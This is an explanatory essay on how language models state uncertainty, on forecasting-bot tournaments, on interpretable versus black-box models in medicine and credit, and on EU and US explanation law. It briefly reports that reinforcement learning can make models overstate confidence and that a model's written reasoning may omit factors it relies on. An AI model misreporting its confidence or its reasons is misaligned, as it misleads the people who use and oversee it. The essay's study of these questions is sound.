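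No method was clearly best with a stronger model and harder questions either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares the methods on 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement among repeated answers had the highest correlation with being right (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence). Stated confidence was better for choosing which questions to answer, but with so few questions, all of these differences could be due to chance. The paper concludes that no single measure is reliable enough for choosing which questions to answer.

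### What training for reasoning does to calibration

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, admitting doubt does not increase it. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to describe their own behaviour accurately, cites evidence that these models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse. But Kim and Kang cite a paper by Yoon and colleagues (2025) titled *Reasoning models better express their confidence*. Both effects are possible, because working through a problem may expose doubts that a quick answer would hide, while the reward makes the model less likely to report them.

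One remedy is to change the reward. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that adds a penalty based on the Brier score. For a model that states a confidence of c and is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The expected penalty is smallest when c = p. If p is 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60 per cent and 0.40 for stating 100 per cent, so exaggerating confidence no longer improves the score.

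Training of this general kind helps, but the remaining error can be large, especially on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a training method called CalibSFT. One measure takes the most common of several answers and averages the confidence stated with it. CalibSFT reduced the calibration error of that measure from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those in the training data, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on others. An average error of 18 points is large for a decision with a threshold of 20 per cent. A hospital can recalibrate the figures on its own cases, as with any other model, but it needs a separate check for each kind of question, because the errors Sharma and colleagues found went in opposite directions on different questions.

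### When the model can ask

Suppose a doctor writes to a language model, "My patient is 70 and has pneumonia. Can she go home?" The answer is uncertain because the message doesn't give her blood oxygen. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual division of uncertainty into aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) breaks down here. Given only that message, no amount of training data would remove the uncertainty, so it looks aleatoric. But the doctor can supply the oxygen reading in reply to a follow-up question, which makes the same uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. When the follow-up questions stop, any remaining uncertainty becomes aleatoric again, at least until the doctor is asked another one.

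Kirchhof and colleagues answer the possible objection that a blood test does the same for a model of tabular data. They reply that a new column changes the kind of input the model takes, so it is no surprise if the uncertainty changes category, whereas a chatbot's input is text both before and after the question. They agree with earlier work in engineering that the label only records which doubts someone intends to reduce.

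Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, prefer to keep the word "epistemic" and widen it to cover any uncertainty that an available question, search or test could reduce. They measure this by the expected fall in entropy. Suppose the 70-year-old's risk is 25 per cent, and an oxygen reading would change it to 45 per cent or 5 per cent with equal probability. The reading would cut entropy by about a fifth, from 0.81 bits to an average of 0.64, but at the hospital's usual costs it would halve the expected loss, from 0.75 units to an average of 0.375. An assistant that chose its questions by entropy alone could therefore skip one that the doctor badly needs.

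The two papers disagree mostly about words, and both want models that ask or look things up instead of just refusing to answer. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the old division is still useful for choosing training data, and that a plain number is better when another program will use the result. They add that people will stop using a model that asks too many questions. When doubts remain, they want the model to describe the possible answers and what would decide between them. This may help people less than the researchers hope, since more detailed displays of uncertainty didn't make Villavicencio and colleagues' participants more careful.

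### A good record with nothing to read

Forecasting shows how much can be done with language models without understanding how they work. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, most of which use language models to gather news and estimate probabilities. The questions concern future events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, so no model can have seen the answers in training. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their forecasts.

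For a yes-or-no question, the score that compares the two teams is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

Like the Brier score, this score rewards calibration. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20, roughly as if they had given 49 per cent to outcomes that the professionals gave 60. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, roughly as if the bots had given 60 per cent to outcomes that the professionals gave 60.2.

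The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Metaculus warned after the spring round that such a result doesn't prove the teams are equal, because with 99 questions the true gap could have been anywhere from about 5 points in the professionals' favour to 2 in the bots'. The bot team in the tie also included only the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

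Getting this result did not require interpreting a network's internals or trusting its stated reasons. If new cases resemble the old ones, a record of scored forecasts is a better guide than any explanation to whether a system's probabilities are good enough to act on.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that language models probably forecast as accurately as the best human forecasters on that benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark's questions differ from the ones decision-makers ask, though the company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. Some ForecastBench questions also come with a market's current estimate, which a system can copy. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous blogger Dominus (2026) calculates that none of 527 forecasters had demonstrably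 beaten the estimate they were shown. If that is right, a good score on those questions is weak evidence of how well a system would forecast without a market estimate.

A track record applies to a whole system, including its prompt and news sources, so a new version starts without one. When Metaculus ran many models with the same prompt in spring 2026, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6, although the difference could be due to chance.

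Hospitals face two further problems. First, treatment changes the outcomes in a hospital's records, whereas tournament forecasts rarely affect the events they predict. The pneumonia model with the asthma pattern would therefore have had an excellent track record. Second, serious faults may be too rare to show up in testing. A fault that affects one patient in 200 has a 22 per cent chance of never appearing in 300 test cases (0.995³⁰⁰).

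Written reasons can reveal such faults but cannot rule them out. If a model writes that a patient's asthma lowers her risk, a doctor can spot the error and act on it at once. But as the hint tests show, the model may still rely on this pattern when its reasoning never mentions asthma.

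## Ethical arguments and legal duties in high-stakes decisions

A hospital can know that a model has a good record without anyone knowing how it works. Whether doctors may rely on that record alone is partly an ethical question, because the patient suffers if the model is wrong. People may also be owed reasons when the model is right, for example if they are refused a loan or a scarce treatment. Philosophers disagree about how much accuracy should be given up to provide those reasons. Legislators in the EU and the United States already require some of them to be given.

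### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody fully understands why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used the example of medicine to defend black boxes. His argument is roughly this:

1. Doctors may use a treatment that nobody can explain if careful trials show that it works.
2. A black-box model is like such a treatment in the ways that matter.
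3. So doctors may use a black-box model if careful trials show that it is reliable.

On this view, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because people can understand it harms patients for little benefit. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, which defends interpretable systems, quotes the charge that this preference is a "lethal prejudice". Medical history gives the argument some support. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, based on a plausible theory that this would stop the cancer returning. By the time trials showed that the theory was wrong, many women had had needlessly drastic operations.

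*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) disputes the comparison between models and drugs. If a drug trial includes the relevant groups of patients, its results often carry over to ordinary care. But a model's results may not carry over even to another hospital in the same city, because that hospital may use different cameras or label its data differently. One model for detecting eye damage from diabetes outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the photographs unusable. Models that seemed to recognise Covid-19 in chest X-rays often relied on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

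London could accept all this and ask for a trial in every hospital that uses the model. That would answer the objection in principle, but the trials would be expensive, and each hospital would have to repeat its trial whenever its cameras or patient population changed.

Defenders of tested black boxes can also reply that the pneumonia model in the asthma case was right about who would die under ordinary care, which for asthmatic patients included intensive care. It could have helped doctors find patients who needed more than the usual treatment. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely go home. On this view, each model should be used only for the task on which it was tested. This is good advice, but somebody has to notice that the two tasks differ, and in that project people noticed because they could read a model's rules.

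Grote thinks opacity matters in healthcare when it makes it harder to check that a model will work beyond its training data, or harder for doctors to make good decisions with the model. He doubts that small trees or linear models can replace the best neural networks for medical images, so he defends a more moderate kind of interpretability, in which a network includes parts that people can follow. His main example is a system for breast X-rays. It compares the edge of a growth with examples that radiologists have marked, and shows the doctor which region it used and how well that region matches the examples.

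Grote prefers a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs stably to one that does better under some conditions but "can go horribly wrong" under others. Most doctors would probably agree. But this comparison assumes that the interpretable model is more stable, and a hospital can test the stability of both models without understanding how either works. Grote accepts that the case for interpretable models in medicine still needs more evidence.

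### Who gets the dialysis machine?

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, agree with London about diagnosis. They would use a black box if it were better at detecting abnormal heart rhythms. They also oppose rules requiring a post-hoc explanation with every prediction, because such explanations give doctors only "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how the model works. They would prefer regulators to require clinical trials, which most AI devices then on the American market had not needed.

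*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can help people understand how a black-box model behaves and make doctors who use it more accurate. Experiments with doctors have found some such benefits, but not consistently.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for scarce goods. Suppose a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model's estimates of kidney damage to decide who gets one. Their argument for a readable model can be put like this:

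1. People who compete for a scarce good are owed a fair procedure as well as a good result.
2. A fair procedure requires clear rules that people can know in advance.
3. An interpretable model provides such rules and a black box does not.
4. So it can be right to use an interpretable model even if it is less accurate.

Lost accuracy harms particular patients. In an invented example, there are 20 machines for 100 patients, and a black box finds 16 of the 20 who would benefit most, while a scorecard finds 14. With the scorecard, two more machines go to patients who would benefit less. Babic and colleagues call the lost accuracy "the price we pay for procedural fairness". The two patients who lose out could reasonably ask what justifies this. The best answer is that every patient can check that the same rule applied to everyone and that no one could favour a friend.

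It is less clear that the model itself must be readable for this. The hospital could announce that the 20 patients with the worst kidney damage will get the machines, and use the black box only to measure the damage. Patients don't usually understand how a laboratory analyses their blood either, and few would call a decision unfair for that reason. This argument is fairly strong if the model estimates something physical that doctors can check in other ways, but much weaker if it predicts who will "benefit", because that prediction might depend on income or family support, which many people think should not count. With a scorecard, patients could at least see whether those factors were used.

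### Can the facts settle the choice?

Many philosophers think that nobody can choose between accuracy and interpretability without moral values. They rely on an older argument about science, known as the argument from inductive risk. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when they have enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Grote and Buchholz accept that moral values affect machine learning in many ways, but think that this particular choice often doesn't need them:

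1. A real trade-off exists only if nobody can have both qualities and neither option is clearly better.
2. Once the purpose and setting are specified, modellers can often find a model with both qualities, or see that one quality clearly matters more.
3. Finding this out takes knowledge of the models and the task, not moral judgement.
4. So people can often make the choice without appealing to moral values.

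They use re-arrest prediction as an example of a task where a model can be both accurate and interpretable. In Rudin's account, a short list of rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS. They use AlphaFold as an example where accuracy matters more, because biologists can test its predictions by experiment. They also expect some conflicts between accuracy and interpretability to fade with time. After an opaque model makes a discovery, researchers may learn which parts of the model matter and build a simpler one, although nobody had tried this with AlphaFold when they wrote.

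They say that the breast X-ray system's accuracy comes close to the state of the art, and count it as an example of a model that is both accurate and interpretable. But Grote's earlier paper reports that its AUC was about 7 points below that of radiologists, who scored 0.91, and that it was unclear how the system compared with an unrestricted network. In cancer screening, deciding whether a gap is small enough to ignore depends on how bad it is to miss a tumour, which is a moral question as well as a medical one. Choosing the margin that defines the set of near-best models involves the same kind of judgement.

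So people often rely on moral values again when they decide what counts as "equally accurate". Grote and Buchholz accept that some cases will have no purely factual solution, and they leave out large general-purpose models, for which even accuracy is hard to define. Their order of work is still sensible, because if a scorecard and a black box lead to the same decisions at the hospital's threshold, nobody needs to debate how much readability matters.

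### From accurate models to accurate decisions

London and Babic and colleagues both assume that a less accurate model means less accurate decisions. Fazelpour rejects that assumption:

1. People care about good decisions, and a model's accuracy matters only as a means to them.
2. The choice of what to predict, the people who use the prediction, and changes over time all affect the decision.
3. Because of these, a less accurate model can lead to better decisions.
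4. So a conflict between two properties of models does not prove that the values behind them conflict.

The choice of what to predict matters because records often lack the outcome that people care about. Some American healthcare organisations wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but used a model that predicted spending on care. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, for reasons that included injustice. A model that predicted spending slightly less accurately but need much more accurately would have been better for patients, even though it would have scored lower on the test data. Making the spending model fully interpretable would not have fixed this problem.

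A model's users matter because their mistakes can overlap with the model's or offset them. Research on groups has found that the best team may not include the best individuals, since people who make the same mistakes can't correct one another. Similarly, a hospital might do better with a less accurate model if its doctors tend to catch that model's mistakes. The scorecard discussed earlier was worth choosing only if its readability helped staff catch many more of its misses.

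A model's effect on decisions can change over time, partly because developers update it. Suppose doctors have learned that a model is reliable for patients over 80, so they check its advice only for younger patients. A new version makes fewer mistakes overall but more for patients over 80, and the doctors miss these because they don't check that advice. The hospital might be better off with a slightly less accurate update that stays reliable for patients over 80, as its doctors expect.

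The weak point in this argument is the word "can", because readable models may not improve people's decisions in practice. In the experiment with apartment prices, people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at catching its large errors. Fazelpour reasonably warns against judging the value of understanding by the failure of particular techniques, but a hospital has to pick one. Grote and Buchholz doubt that the existing experiments support the hope that readable models make up for lower accuracy in this way. The argument establishes that the hospital should measure the decisions people make with each model, but not that it should expect readable models to lead to better ones.

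Fazelpour adds that looking at whole institutions reveals other conflicts. For example, a committee may agree to admit "good applicants" only because its members understand the phrase differently. A model needs one definition, and writing it down could restart their disagreement.

### What stated uncertainty can contribute

A trial of a black-box model measures how often it is right. A doctor also wants to know whether it is wrong about the patient in front of her. People often ask for explanations for this reason, but a reliable probability may serve her better, and the hospital can test it in the same trial. For example, if the model reads heart traces, she may mostly need to know which traces deserve a second look. London's argument is therefore stronger if the model reports its uncertainty well.

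Reporting a model's uncertainty does not resolve Grote's objection. A new camera that makes the predictions wrong can also make the probabilities wrong, and a prediction set loses its guarantee when new patients differ from those used for calibration. Reporting uncertainty also would not have exposed the asthma pattern, because the predicted low risk was accurate for asthmatic patients who received intensive care.

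Fazelpour points out that requiring uncertainty estimates can restrict the choice of model, because these estimates have a firmer theoretical basis for linear and logistic models than for deep networks. A hospital that insists on them might therefore end up with a simpler model. This applies mainly to methods that depend on the model's form. Conformal prediction gives its average guarantee with any model, so a hospital that accepts that guarantee can keep its neural network.

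In the dialysis case, accounting for uncertainty could make the procedure fairer. If equally good models disagree about which patient should get the last machine, whoever picked the model has in effect picked the patient, even if the model is easy to interpret. The hospital could instead draw lots among the patients the models can't reliably rank. But uncertainty estimates wouldn't replace explaining the decision. A patient who hears that her estimated benefit is "between 15 and 35 per cent" learns that the decision was close, but not whether her age or her income counted against her.

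### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

European law gives people a right to reasons in some of these cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. When such a decision is allowed under a contract or with consent, the person must be able to contest it and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

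In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it makes or ends a contract (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). The ruling removed much of a bureau's defence that it only supplies the score and somebody else makes the decision.

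The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) concerns what a credit bureau must explain about an automated assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how it had reached that result, the bureau gave her a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard her case, the information she received indicated very good credit.

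An expert appointed by that court thought she needed much more: her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different answers got the same value. For her to check this, the bureau would also have had to give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. She must be able to understand which of her data the bureau used and how. The bureau must explain the calculation even if it is complex, but neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result,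 which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The bureau has no general right to refuse an explanation because of trade secrets. If it thinks an explanation would reveal one, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. An Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk was therefore incompatible with EU law. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Vienna court must still decide the dispute, but the CJEU's interpretation also binds other national courts facing the same issue.

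The judgment does not require an interpretable model, though one would make compliance easier. A bureau with a short scorecard could list CK's points and say how many more she needed. A bureau with a black box would have to use a post-hoc method, and it is unsettled how rough an approximation can be and still describe the procedure "actually applied". A linear copy that disagrees with the black box about some applicants might be too rough. A counterfactual calculated from the black box itself would be true, but it might reveal little about how the model treats anyone else.

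The Court discussed only the accuracy of the personal data, which people can check under a separate part of Article 15. It did not say how accurate a credit score must be, or that the bureau must state how unsure it is of the score.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for uses that it classes as high-risk. These include assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits and sorting emergency patients by urgency. AI in many medical devices also counts as high-risk. Four articles bear directly on accuracy and reasons:

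| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The organisation using the system must be able to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state its accuracy and known limits. |
| 14, human oversight | The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own over-reliance, and override or stop it. |
| 15, accuracy | The system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life, and its maker must declare how accurate it is and by what measures. |
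| 86, explanation | A person whom a decision seriously affects can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. |

An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the duties in Articles 13 to 15 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation covers only listed uses, so it depends on the same classification.

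Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one way, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision with a system's help. Otherwise, a patient or borrower could lose the right to an explanation because an employee clicked "approve". Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

None of the four articles requires an interpretable model, sets a minimum accuracy, or explicitly requires a system to report the uncertainty of each prediction. The last omission is surprising because under Article 14 people are supposed to know when to override the system. A doctor can't tell from an overall accuracy figure in the instructions which predictions to doubt, and the experiments with people suggest that an explanation often won't help either. A maker could still meet these duties partly by providing calibrated probabilities, which would help users interpret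 the output.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, however complicated its model is. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually used, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan.

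The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. With invented numbers:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 25 | 15 |
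| Debt compared with income | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 28 | 40 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the applicant lost the most points on her job (15) and her debt (10). Compared with all applicants, she lost the most on her debt (15) and her credit history (10). Both pairs of reasons are accurate and the scorecard is completely transparent, but if the lender gives her two reasons, they still depend on which comparison it chose. A black-box model doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP, which adds further choices of this kind.

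The notice can also be brief. According to the commentary, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. This falls short of what the EU Court expects, because it doesn't tell the applicant how much longer she would have needed to live at her address.

Regulation B deals with accuracy mainly where a lender wants to use age to score applicants. It allows this only if the scoring system is statistically sound and the lender rechecks it periodically. It does not require the lender to state how uncertain a score is, so an applicant just below the cut-off gets the same kind of notice as one far below it.

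### Grounds for overturning a decision

An applicant can receive an explanation that satisfies the law and still have no argument against the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates three purposes of explanation that are often confused. Justification concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, and experts have to show that it is reliable. Recourse means helping a person get a better decision next time, for example by telling a job applicant that one more internship would have got her an interview. Contestability means giving her enough information to demand that the decision already made be revoked, though she has to find the error herself.

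Counterfactual explanations are more useful for recourse than for contesting a decision. An applicant who is told "You would have got the loan with €5,000 more income" knows what to aim for, but not whether the bank recorded her present income correctly. Huang and Grote conclude that such explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the calculation.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make the problem more precise. Let x be the applicant's true details and p(x) the true probability that people with those details repay. By its own standards, the bank should lend if

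p(x) > τ

where τ is the lowest probability of repayment that it accepts. What it actually does is lend if

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the details in its records and p̂ is the model's estimate. The decision can go wrong because the records are wrong, because the model is wrong, or both. Even if neither is wrong, the bank may refuse someone who would in fact have repaid.

Now suppose the bank refuses a woman a loan of €10,000, and an explanation reveals that it would have lent her €11,000. (This example is invented.) She rightly finds that absurd, since a larger loan should not be easier to repay. The bank must have made a mistake somewhere. But the mistake may be its willingness to lend €11,000, in which case it was right to refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the common post-hoc methods have this limit in general. Even together with sound common sense, they can reveal an error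 about some case similar to hers, but not that the decision about her was wrong. They therefore look for stronger evidence and identify three kinds:

- **Incorrect details.** The records contain a mistake, and correcting it would change the decision.
- **Conflicting models.** Other models with equally good support would have decided differently.
- **Overruling evidence.** A fact that the model did not consider settles the matter, as when a student accused of cheating can prove that she wrote the work herself.

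Incorrect personal data is the most practical ground for contesting a decision, because the GDPR already lets people see and correct their data. Such errors are also likely to be common in systems with as many inputs as COMPAS.

Conflict between models is a form of uncertainty, and a statement of uncertainty can show this conflict, while an explanation of one model can't. If half of the equally good models would have approved the loan, the bank can hardly say that its evidence supported a refusal. But such conflicts probably shouldn't always reverse a decision. Near-best models can conflict over a large share of people, as they did in the re-arrest data. If a bank with that much conflict reversed every contested refusal, while nobody contested its approvals, it would take more risk than it had chosen to. Sending the case to a person for review seems more reasonable. Applicants can't train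 rival models themselves, so they depend on the bank or a regulator to look for them.

Overruling evidence is the strongest of the three because it concerns the truth, not just what the records support. It works best when the disputed fact lies in the past. Evidence can show whether a student cheated, for example, but nobody can prove that a refused borrower would have repaid the loan. The borrower can at most offer facts that make repayment much more likely, such as a new job missing from the model's data.

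Huang and Grote also propose letting people test the model on a limited number of cases of their own. Babic and colleagues suggest something similar for medical AI, partly because people are more willing to accept predictions from a model they can try out. A borrower who suspects that the bank has her income wrong could enter the right figure and see whether the answer changes. If it does, she can point to a specific error that a counterfactual chosen by the bank might never have revealed.
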